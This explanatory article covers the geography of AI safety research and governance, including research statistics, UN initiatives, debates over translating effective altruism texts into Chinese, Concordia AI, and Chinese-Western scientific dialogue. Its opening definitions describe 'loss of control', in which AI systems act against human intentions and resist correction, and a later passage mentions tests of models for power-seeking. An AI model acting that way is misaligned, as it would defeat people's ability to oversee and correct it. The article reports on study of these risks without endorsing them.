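# Bringing Asia into the debate on AI safety and governance

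## How discussion of AI risk came to be concentrated in English-speaking countries

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether because people misuse a system, the system malfunctions, or people can no longer control it. The field took shape in the 2000s around a few institutes in the United States and Britain, and most of its organisations are still based there. But much of the world's AI now comes from Asia, and Asians make up a large share of its users. Researchers, charities and governments have tried to bring Asian scientists, officials and publics into the discussion through translations, courses, conferences and diplomatic talks. They disagree about the purpose of this outreach, and some doubt that it should happen at all. Both the outreach and the disagreement mostly concern China.

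*AI governance* means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that guide how people build and use AI. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or beyond. Examples include a pandemic engineered with the help of AI and *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

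An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed body that studies or tests advanced models for such risks, or represents its country on the subject. Britain and the United States set up theirs in 2023. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's "self-described counterpart" to those institutes. Diplomats also distinguish official talks between governments (*Track I*) from unofficial talks among scholars, scientists and former officials (*Track II*). People at a Track II meeting can speak more freely, partly because they cannot commit their governments to anything.

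The word "safety" is harder to define, which affects every attempt to measure the field's size. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work to reduce bias in hiring software meets that definition. But the paper also gives evidence that members of the AI safety community often speak and act as if the field were narrower. The broad definition includes a great deal of ordinary computer science, while the self-described community has perhaps a hundred organisations.

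### From mailing lists to institutes

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) traces the narrower community to transhumanism, a movement that looks forward to technology changing human nature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. By 2005 its staff had come to think AGI might kill everyone, and they began working to prevent that. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Around 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Members of the two groups argued on shared mailing lists for more than a decade, and Bostrom drew on those arguments for *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the subject widely known.

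Both institutes held that giving AGI human values is an extremely hard technical problem and that progress in AI would at some point accelerate sharply. Only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research, and critics have criticised them for this. But they wrote most of the early influential articles, and researchers still use the terms they favoured, especially "alignment".

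The institutes had personal ties to the industry from early on. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, founders of the London company DeepMind, to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. People who call themselves rationalists gathered on a shared blog, LessWrong, and their culture spread through Silicon Valley. From about 2011 they increasingly overlapped with effective altruism, a movement started by Oxford academics that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

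Larger institutions followed in the 2010s. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists eight that began in that decade, all in Britain or the United States, including two centres at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, and OpenAI. The timeline names Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker close to effective altruism, as the key funders.

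*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies web forums, career advising, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as the practices that sustain the AI safety community. The paper opens with an imagined recruit, a computer science student at an American university who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers after work. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to this network through the FTX Future Fund. The network continued after the fund dissolved within the year, when the exchange behind it went bankrupt.

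Much of the thinking on AI risk was never published in journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that developed its ideas outside universities, which freed it from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived it of some of academia's strengths. The collection of the field's writing in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) includes 707 full-length papers from the main preprint server, 2,138 pieces from a single website (the Alignment Forum), and 1,326 from blogs and personal sites. Forum posts are often short, so these counts exaggerate the imbalance. Still, a scientist in Seoul or Beijing who read only conference papers would have missed much of the discussion.

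### Papers, people and money

The most systematic figures on research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that about 30,000 AI safety articles were released between 2017 and 2022, about 2% of all AI research. Forty per cent had American authors and 12% Chinese authors. Among the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, the shares were 58% and 20%. ETO has since updated the count twice, in *Still a drop in the bucket* and on its *AI safety* data page.

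| Years covered | Safety articles | US share | Chinese share | US share of most cited | Chinese share of most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied by the shares) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Part of the apparent near-halving of the American share is probably an artefact. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023, but the newest page lists only 11,829 for 2019–2024. American output grew by 66% over that later period, so dropping an early year and adding a late one should have raised the count. The underlying data or the sorting has evidently changed. Missing information about authors may also have played a part. ETO's *Documentation* explains that articles with no recorded affiliation stay in the world total but may count for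 no country, which lowers every national share.

The ratio between American and Chinese output is a better guide, since such gaps would distort it only if they affected one country more than the other. American articles outnumbered Chinese ones by more than three to one in the first period, two and a half to one in the second, and about 1.7 to one in the third. Among the most-cited articles, the ratio fell from nearly three to one to 1.8 to one. So the American lead is real but shrinking. Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, and Indian output by 1,481%, though Indian articles receive far fewer citations on average. Tsinghua University in Beijing now has more of the most-cited articles than any other institution, with 145 compared with Carnegie Mellon's 126. Singapore ranks seventh among countries by number of most-cited articles, ahead of India and South Korea. Japan ranks tenth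 by total output but is outside the top ten for most-cited articles.

These figures rest on what ETO calls "a very broad definition". The prominent research clusters it covers include data poisoning, gender bias and explainable machine learning, which most people who worry about catastrophe would put at the edge of their field. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counts a narrower kind of work. It found nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in China over the half-year to spring 2024, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. That is a rate of about 180 a year, compared with more than 1,100 a year under ETO's definition (6,772 articles in six years).

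A newer count suggests a sharper shift. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks papers at six leading conferences on "responsible AI", a category that covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. In 2024 the United States had 788 such papers and China had 322. In 2025 China had 812 and the United States had 394. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's general lead in AI publishing. But American papers halved in one year while the total rose by 19%, and a change that abrupt should be checked against at least another year of data before anyone relies on it. The United States remains ahead over the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

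Staff are harder to count. Estimates from within the field in 2025 suggest that about 1,100 people work on AI safety full-time, some 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and advocacy. Chinese groups account for roughly 45 of them, or 4%. That figure is surely too low, because the underlying list covers organisations that an English-speaking compiler could find online and omits some Chinese groups that openly describe their work as AI safety. For every country, the list also misses people who do safety research in ordinary university departments.

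There is even less evidence about funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Many people believe that nearly all AI safety funding stays in English-speaking countries, which is plausible, but there seems to be no breakdown by country to confirm it.

### The 118 countries

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a United Nations expert advisory body, gives the best-known count of which governments have joined international AI initiatives. It covers seven initiatives from outside the UN system, including the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. In total, 118 countries belonged to none of the seven, including 44 of the 54 states in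 the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 48 of the 54 in its African group. Every state in the Western European group belonged to at least one.

Seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. One of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, so no country outside the G7 could have belonged to all seven. The count is therefore not very informative, although people often quote it alongside the 118.

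The sample also left out regional agreements and the UN's own instruments, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. This matters for Asia because a country can be absent from all seven of the UN's chosen initiatives and still be working on AI policy with its neighbours. Bennett School's *Plural Pragmatism* (2026) analyses 327 official policy documents from four bodies, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. It concludes that the usual account, in which the United States and China race while the European Union writes the rules, misrepresents what is happening. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), which draws on a database of policy initiatives, also finds growing activity in South Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, though most documented initiatives are still in high-income countries.

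Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* disputes that the pattern is ominous, arguing that G7 members took the lead because AI has advanced most in their countries. This does not explain well why China was not among the full participants while Canada and Italy were, since China is second only to the United States by most measures of AI development. Membership of older diplomatic groups predicts which countries were full participants better than their progress in AI does.

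Since 2024 the UN has tried to include every state in discussions of AI governance. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* reports that the UN launched two bodies at a General Assembly meeting in September 2025, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel. Formally, this includes all 193 member states. Nobody appears to have repeated the UN's 2024 count, which found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, and UN News (2025) was still quoting that figure a year after its publication.

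The panel's preliminary report informed a summit in Geneva in July 2026. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the report describes governance as fragmented across more than 40 types of instrument, largely voluntary and concentrated in companies. If so, a seat at the UN gives a government limited influence over the companies that make most of the decisions. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that someone in Geneva asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, how the UN would offer the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". Baerbock began by conceding that the UN is only the sum of its member states.

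### Why there?

The presence of AI companies does not fully explain why discussion of AI risk is concentrated in English-speaking countries. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was founded a decade before DeepMind and fifteen years before OpenAI. DeepMind's founders met their first investor through MIRI, so people worried about AI influenced the companies building it at least as early as those companies influenced them. The volume of AI research does not explain the pattern well either. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that the five biggest producers of AI articles between 2017 and 2022 were all Chinese institutions. Yet Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, using ETO's data for 2017 to 2021, reported that 5% of American AI papers dealt with safety, compared with only 1% of Chinese ones.

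A weaker version of the explanation holds up better, because China lacked companies at the frontier for most of that time. Another chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. By March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model led by just 2.7%. Chinese safety research has grown fastest in the years when Chinese companies were closing that gap. The two trends may share a cause, such as the general expansion of Chinese science.

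Money explains the growth of the institutes better than it explains the distribution of papers. MIRI depended on a small group of private donors, and Open Philanthropy and the FTX fund later paid for many of the organisations that followed. The sector would probably not exist without wealthy Americans who took AI risk seriously. Research on bias in AI is a useful comparison because it belongs largely to the separate tradition of AI ethics, whose members often see themselves as opponents of the AI safety community. ETO finds that the United States leads China in safety research by less than two to one. In bias research, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 389 American papers, 79 British, 60 Chinese and 25 Indian. In general fairness research, the Chinese share is 1.5%. The American lead over China is therefore larger in a field that effective altruist donors did not create. Something broader must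 be at work, perhaps the prominence of American universities in research that joins computing to social questions, or the tendency of Chinese researchers to choose technical topics.

Recruitment through personal networks is the explanation that best fits the early history. The founders met on mailing lists, the next cohort came through LessWrong and student groups, and donors knew the people they funded. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that the result is a "near-monoculture". Such a network reaches people who already read its forums, and some of its members decided early on against translating its core texts into Chinese. But the evidence is descriptive. No study has followed comparable students in, for example, Boston and Bangalore to see how much access to the network changed their careers.

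The language barrier is a weaker explanation than it seems, at least for formal research. Chinese scientists publish a great deal in English. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of all AI publications at nearly 36% by 2025, up from under 5% in 2000. If English were the main barrier, it should have held back Chinese work on computer vision as much as Chinese work on safety, and it did not. Language could matter more for the forums, where the writing is long, informal and full of in-jokes, and for research on how models behave in other languages, which is scarce.

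The concentration may be partly an artefact of how articles are counted. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made it difficult to obtain data on publications in Chinese. ETO warns that this excludes a significant amount of research and that its figures on China should be read with particular care. In 2017–2022, American authors had roughly 12,000 safety articles and Chinese authors 3,600. To draw level, China would have needed some 8,400 more articles with no English title or abstract, more than twice the number ETO found. For 2019–2024, the gap is about 5,000 articles, which is less than the 6,772 Chinese articles ETO found. Parity in the number of articles is therefore conceivable now, as it was not a few years ago.

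The undercount is a much weaker explanation for why safety makes up a smaller share of AI research in China than in the United States. ETO calculated both shares from English-language articles, so the missing work could close the gap only if Chinese researchers write in Chinese far more often about safety than about the rest of AI. That may be true of policy writing for Chinese officials, but it seems less likely for technical papers.

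Migration also makes the national labels less clear. ETO assigns an article to the country of the author's institution, so a paper that a Tsinghua graduate writes at Stanford counts as American. Some of the apparent American dominance is therefore the work of people who grew up and trained in Asia. Stanford HAI reports that the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

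## Whether and how to carry AI safety ideas into China

Much of the early debate about taking AI safety to China was among effective altruists. By 2018, many leading members of the movement ranked catastrophic risks from new technology, including AI, above global health, so anyone who translated the movement's books or started an effective altruism student group was also spreading ideas about AI safety.

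### The case for waiting

In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, advised the effective altruism movement to put off most translation. Todd had lived in China for almost a year, spoke basic Chinese and had attended a retreat in Hong Kong about effective altruism in China. The advice applied to every language, but Todd thought the delay should be longest where the culture was most distant, and named Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

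The main worry was that first impressions are hard to undo. Many people in Britain and the United States still believed that 80,000 Hours mainly recommended "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The charity had repeatedly said that other careers usually do more good, but old web pages and press articles stay online. Todd called this "lock-in" and thought the risk was especially high in China, where the government might also censor the movement.

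Vocabulary was another problem. The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implies great self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign, and officials might not welcome it because it ended in the suffix used for political doctrines such as socialism. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie video game *Resident Evil*.

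Even if every term had been translated perfectly, the examples in Western introductions to effective altruism would not have suited Chinese readers. They focused on giving to charities in Africa, but few Chinese donors give abroad, and foreign charities are not allowed to raise funds in China. Todd suggested imagining what William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement, would have written if he had been Chinese. Such a book might quote Mozi, who argued for universal concern around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

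Todd also doubted the value of large audiences. If a committed member puts in ten times the effort of a casual one and uses it ten times as effectively, they do a hundred times as much good. The numbers are only illustrative, but by this reasoning one Chinese speaker who understood the ideas thoroughly was worth more than thousands who had vaguely heard of them. Todd proposed starting with conversations and small events, building a community of about a hundred people, testing written material on them, and only then publishing.

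### Replies to Todd

Several readers answered that these were mostly arguments against publicity, and that a group can translate a text without publicising it. Leaders of small groups abroad wanted something in their own language to discuss with their members, who otherwise struggled to read the English texts. Todd replied that in practice people who translated books went on to promote them. Todd had also complained that MacAskill's introduction, *Doing Good Better*, was out of date. But English readers were learning the same errors, so this was a reason to write a better book and translate that one.

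The best evidence for lock-in came from Germany and Switzerland. An organiser there reported that MacAskill's and Singer's books had come out in German while much of the more advanced material stayed in English. Journalists kept asking about charitable donations and quoting Singer's views on infanticide, and members needed a lot of practice to steer interviews to other topics.

An organiser of the Czech group questioned Todd's advice to form ties with the movement's centre first, because a trip to its Oxford conference would have cost more than a month's disposable income from an academic salary. Short messages in the press, a few translated articles and some conferences had worked tolerably well for the group. The organiser also thought that new groups might improve on the original ideas, and that the improvements could spread back to Oxford. But Todd pointed out that the Czech founders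 already knew the English material well, and the organiser agreed that China was an extremely difficult case.

A Chinese reader living in the West broadly accepted Todd's argument but doubted that personal recruitment was the safer method in China, because the authorities watch foreign social movements closely. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told the reader that police monitored their activities, limited gatherings to fewer than 20 people and sometimes harassed the missionaries. This evidence is old, second-hand and about religion, but it undermines an assumption in Todd's plan, since a book that a Chinese publisher has cleared for sale may alarm officials less than private meetings organised from abroad.

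Todd later softened the advice, saying it had perhaps been too negative about smaller and culturally closer countries and should have stressed how important expansion was. Todd still favoured building a capable team of native speakers, but then investing heavily in it. Todd also thought the movement was better prepared by then and might already have reached the easiest recruits in English-speaking countries.

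Machine translation has since made delay harder to enforce. In 2025 one enthusiast had an Anthropic model translate a long essay on AI risk into 17 languages for about $45. Friends who read the French and Greek versions found the content accurate but the style lifeless or foreign. The Polish version translated "alignment" with a word for levelling ground or settling accounts. No Chinese reader reported on the Mandarin version. Models have improved a great deal since then, and anyone in China can now produce a readable translation of an English text without asking its author. A movement can still choose which texts to promote and which terms to use, but leaving the other texts in English no longer keeps them out of circulation.

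### Books, a fellowship and Concordia AI

The work that followed was closer to Todd's plan than to a publicity campaign. More people took up careers that combined China with catastrophic risk, and according to a notice posted under the name gpcn, this helped support Chinese editions of two books. *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues that machines should remain uncertain about what people want, so that they will accept correction. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, surveys the dangers that could destroy humanity's future and ranks AI as the greatest. Their Chinese titles, AI新生 (roughly "AI: New Life") and 危崖 ("perilous cliff"), avoid the vocabulary that had troubled Todd. The notice still advised against broad outreach and asked volunteers to get in touch before starting anything.

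When Todd revised the 2018 advice, his example of outreach in China that seemed to be going well was the Tianxia Fellowship. Tianxia ("all under heaven") is an old Chinese term for the whole world, so the name has neither the foreign sound nor the political suffix of the first translation. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the fellowship, so it is hard to say how many of its fellows went into AI safety.

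Concordia AI, whose Chinese name is Anyuan (安远), became the most prominent organisation in this area. It was active by February 2022, when one of its analysts gave a talk on Chinese interest in AI safety. *Brian Tse*, a profile of Concordia's founder by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the organisation as a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore AI conference. He has advised the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, and holds posts in China with the World AI Conference, the safety committee of an industry alliance and the think tank of the national science association.

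Todd had argued that the work needed people expert in both cultures, and Tse's career fits that description well. The posts in China presumably help Concordia reach officials and companies. They also give it reasons to be careful about criticising Chinese policy, so its accounts of China need checking against other sources.

Much of Concordia's work is explaining China to foreigners. Tse handed its first survey of Chinese AI safety to other guests at Britain's AI summit in 2023. Concordia's staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations on the findings, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees. In China, Concordia tests models for dangerous behaviour and holds an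 annual forum in Shanghai. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan among the forum's 2026 participants.

Some Westerners have also begun teaching each other about China, whereas in 2018 the movement was asking how to make itself understood there. Volunteers who describe themselves as "non-Chinese folks with backgrounds in China Studies" compiled the *China x AI Reference List* (2025). They flag sources they have reason to think are biased or inaccurate, and invite readers to join discussion groups.

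### A pessimist in 2023

In April 2023, a writer using the name Lao Mein told Western readers that China had hardly any AI safety community. Its forums consisted mostly of expatriates and people living outside the country, who wrote in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. Someone had suggested translating Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction into Chinese as an ambitious project, and Lao Mein begged readers never to attempt it. Concordia, the only significant group, worked solely on field-building (the courses, fellowships and meetings that create a research community). Just one group was doing technical alignment work, and its founder paid for everything out of pocket after failing to navigate the Western grant system.

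Lao Mein thought effective altruism, and perhaps altruism in general, was a bad match for China. Lao Mein was more skeptical than Todd, who believed the right people could adapt the ideas, and wanted donors to fund technical alignment research in China instead. Such research might help solve the alignment problem, but its more urgent benefit would be to create a community of Chinese scientists who could sway elite opinion and eventually policy.

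There was already some evidence that elite opinion was less closed than this implied. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, had published an article with colleagues on the risks of AGI. It summarised possible approaches to alignment from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cited other standard Western works. Within weeks of Lao Mein's post, several well-known Chinese figures signed a one-sentence international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together, began later in 2023.

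Lao Mein had warned against reading much into such gestures, since a remark in a paper from Peking University does not show that Chinese intellectuals take the subject seriously. That is fair, because a citation or a signature takes little effort. But the article by Huang and Gao suggests that these ideas could reach influential people through ordinary scientific reading, with or without a Chinese effective altruism movement.

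### The growth of technical research

Concordia has counted Chinese papers on frontier AI safety since April 2023, the month of Lao Mein's post. The figures up to spring 2024 come from *The State of AI Safety in China*. Those for 2025 and 2026 come from the July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Papers per month | Key research groups |
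|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 (average) | 13 |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 (average) | 11 |
| June 2025 | about 36 | not reported |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

Monthly output rose more than ninefold in about three years. The exact growth rate is uncertain because the last two figures are for single months, which conference deadlines can inflate, but deadlines alone can't explain a rise from 6 to 57.

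The number of groups is harder to interpret. In 2024 Concordia listed a group if one of its researchers was among the last two or three names on at least three papers over the past year, since those names usually belong to the senior researchers who guided the work. The earlier list had used a lower threshold, and five of its 13 groups dropped out for lack of relevant publications. If Concordia kept the three-paper threshold, part of the later rise to 28 groups follows automatically from the rise in papers.

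By these figures, Lao Mein was wrong about Chinese research even in 2023, when Concordia was already finding six papers a month. The two disagree partly because Lao Mein meant groups set up to work on alignment, while most of the groups Concordia counts are ordinary university laboratories whose professors have taken up the subject. Concordia also has an interest in showing that the field it promotes is flourishing. But its 2024 rules were fairly strict, since they excluded safety papers on smaller models, and the topics it lists are familiar from Western safety research. Researchers at Tianjin University tested language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". A team at Peking University worked on ways for a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Others tried to improve Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles.

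The obvious gap in Chinese safety research in 2024 was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Concordia found little such work on large models, partly because Chinese interpretability researchers mostly studied smaller ones. The gap may be closing. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 Concordia bulletin, includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, among the subjects of recent Chinese safety papers.

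Outreach probably did not cause much of this growth. Eight of the 11 groups in 2024 had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who was among the most-cited 2% of scientists in the field. These were established researchers who added safety to their work when Chinese companies were building large language models and people around the world were arguing about ChatGPT. Two of the groups also had strong American connections. One belonged to Microsoft's research arm in Asia, and the ByteDance researchers who wrote the relevant papers were based in the United States. Concordia's meetings and reports may have encouraged some professors, and the translated books may have reached some of their students, but nobody has traced those links.

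A large academic literature on AI safety has not yet led Chinese developers to publish safety results routinely. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results available by the day of release. Companies may test in private, and without a comparable count of American releases, the figure cannot show that Chinese companies are unusually secretive.

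### Who pays

Lao Mein's complaint about money has held up better than the claim about research. Twenty of the 28 groups that Concordia identified in 2026 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored about one paper in ten. Independent safety researchers in China, by contrast, have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for, Nick Corvino argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026. EconoTimes, which reports the essay, cautions that no available figures show how much independent groups receive.

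The general pattern of Chinese giving makes Corvino's account plausible. Charities and Red Cross bodies received an estimated 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, of which companies gave 77% and individuals 22%. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, and no one has worked out how much of that, if any, went to AI safety. In the United States, a few wealthy individuals supported MIRI for years before universities took much interest in AI safety. China's safety research has grown up in universities and state laboratories. Their staff can publish a lot but have less freedom to set up their own organisations, while commercial safety companies have to find customers.

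Western donors cannot easily fill the gap. China's Overseas NGO Law bars a foreign charity from carrying out or financing activities in China unless it registers an office or works through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. The law may partly explain why the founder Lao Mein described could not get a Western grant, although Lao Mein blamed the grant system.

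One newer opening is an AI safety hub in Beijing. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the American podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, describes the host's visit to the hub's launch in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, has also offered doctoral funding, through its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, for research on governance between the two countries. These fellowships would not have paid for the technical alignment work that Lao Mein wanted donors to support.

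## The case for dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists

Safety research is growing in Chinese universities, but Chinese and Western scientists may still disagree about what the dangers are. People who favour dialogue think the two groups need to agree, because some harms from AI would cross borders. A virus designed with an AI system's help would spread like any other. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, and its developer cannot recall it after release, so criminals in one country can use a model built in another. A government that regulates its own companies strictly therefore remains vulnerable to careless ones abroad. Governments may also hesitate to regulate if they expect a rival to take advantage of their caution.

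Meetings of experts could ease this last worry. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) suggests that a published summary of such a meeting can show each country that specialists in the other are worried too. Governments and companies would then be less likely to assume that the other side will take no precautions and so skip their own. Scientists are suited to starting this conversation because they speak only for themselves, and because technical questions often have clearer right answers than political ones. When relations are bad, professors can still hold meetings that officials may have to refuse. The meetings are also cheap, and they are worth holding even if most achieve nothing, because officials who one day want a treaty will need an account of the dangers that both sides accept, and it may take years to produce one.

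### Misunderstanding and disagreement

The fullest academic version of this case is *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), written by five scholars from Cambridge and Beijing. The paper is about AI policy in general and covers catastrophic risk only in a short passage near the end, but its reasoning applies to catastrophic risk at least as well as to other AI policy issues.

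They start with the mistrust between the United States and China, which they attribute partly to political rivalry and partly to a belief that "Eastern" and "Western" values conflict. They argue that misunderstanding causes more of this mistrust than people usually suppose. This is a weaker claim than saying that misunderstanding matters more than real disagreement. They accept that deep disagreements will remain, for example over how the individual relates to the state and how closely civilian and military research should mix.

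Misunderstandings between China and the West can begin with a translation. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions translated this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that China would dominate the AI industries by 2030. Western journalists also described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, but scholars who studied it found a patchwork of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud and local corruption. Chinese observers, in turn, tended to treat the West as if it were all the United States, and so missed how much American and European privacy law differ.

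These cases show that the misunderstandings exist, but nobody has measured how much mistrust they cause. A correct translation of the 2017 plan would still have shown that China wanted to be among the leaders in AI, and that alone might have alarmed American officials. Better information can also reveal that a disagreement is worse than either side thought.

Countries need to agree on only some rules for AI. Cultures weigh the trade-offs in medical care differently, so regional rules for medical AI may be better than global ones. Shared rules are important for military AI, because a crisis could escalate faster than people can intervene if armies automate their responses. Each country might gain an advantage from automating alone, but all of them would be less safe if they all did it. Shared rules are also important when a company builds a system in one region and sells it in another.

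Where countries need to agree, they can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues borrow this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who called such a settlement an "incompletely theorized agreement", and from the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote of an "overlapping consensus". Buddhists and Western liberals, for instance, can support the same human rights despite having very different views of the self. Critics reply that norms reached this way may be too thin to have any moral content, or too fragile to survive pressure. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm should be sturdier with several independent justifications than with one, provided that each party really holds its own justification and was not simply pushed into signing.

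That answer is persuasive for disasters, since almost every moral tradition gives people a reason to avoid them. But the paper cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that did not need shared ethical foundations. This is a poor example, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed, would have supported the point better.

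To explain why powerful states and companies would listen, the paper draws on research about "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem and pass it on to governments. Arms-control specialists did this during the Cold War, and atmospheric scientists did it for the ozone layer. The paper also cites Google's decision in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees protested. Scholars from several countries, including China and Japan, supported the employees, but the pressure came mainly from inside the company, so this is weak evidence that cross-cultural networks have influence. The paper acknowledges that it does not analyse power and political tension in any depth.

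### A workshop and its successors

The paper grew out of a workshop on 11 and 12 July 2019. The participants came from Cambridge and Bath, from Keio University in Japan, and from several Chinese institutions, including Peking University, Fudan University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Several had attended or knew of workshops on the geopolitics of Chinese AI that excluded Chinese participants. The paper's list of institutions includes no American university, although it describes mistrust between Americans and Chinese as the most serious.

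They recommended that academics start joint research projects, translate important papers, rotate major conferences between continents, and create exchange programmes for doctoral students and young researchers. Translation made the fastest early progress. The paper appeared in Chinese, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge announced that Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had launched a translation series. Brian Tse of Concordia AI had already translated OpenAI's charter into Chinese.

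Progress on the other recommendations is harder to credit to the paper. Organisers had planned to hold one large machine-learning conference in Ethiopia in 2020 and another in Seoul in 2021, but the pandemic forced both online. In 2020 the authors knew of only one international fellowship devoted to AI ethics and governance. The Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowships on American and Chinese AI governance are the kind of programme they had in mind, though these fund students rather than arrange exchanges.

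ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng have continued to work together. They chaired a third annual workshop in December 2022, which CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) describes as building on the paper. In 2025 they became co-chairs of the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), which belongs to an alliance of scientific organisations from countries in China's Belt and Road programme. In its founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), AIR Net asks researchers to be neutral and to think long-term, but makes no specific demand of any government or company.

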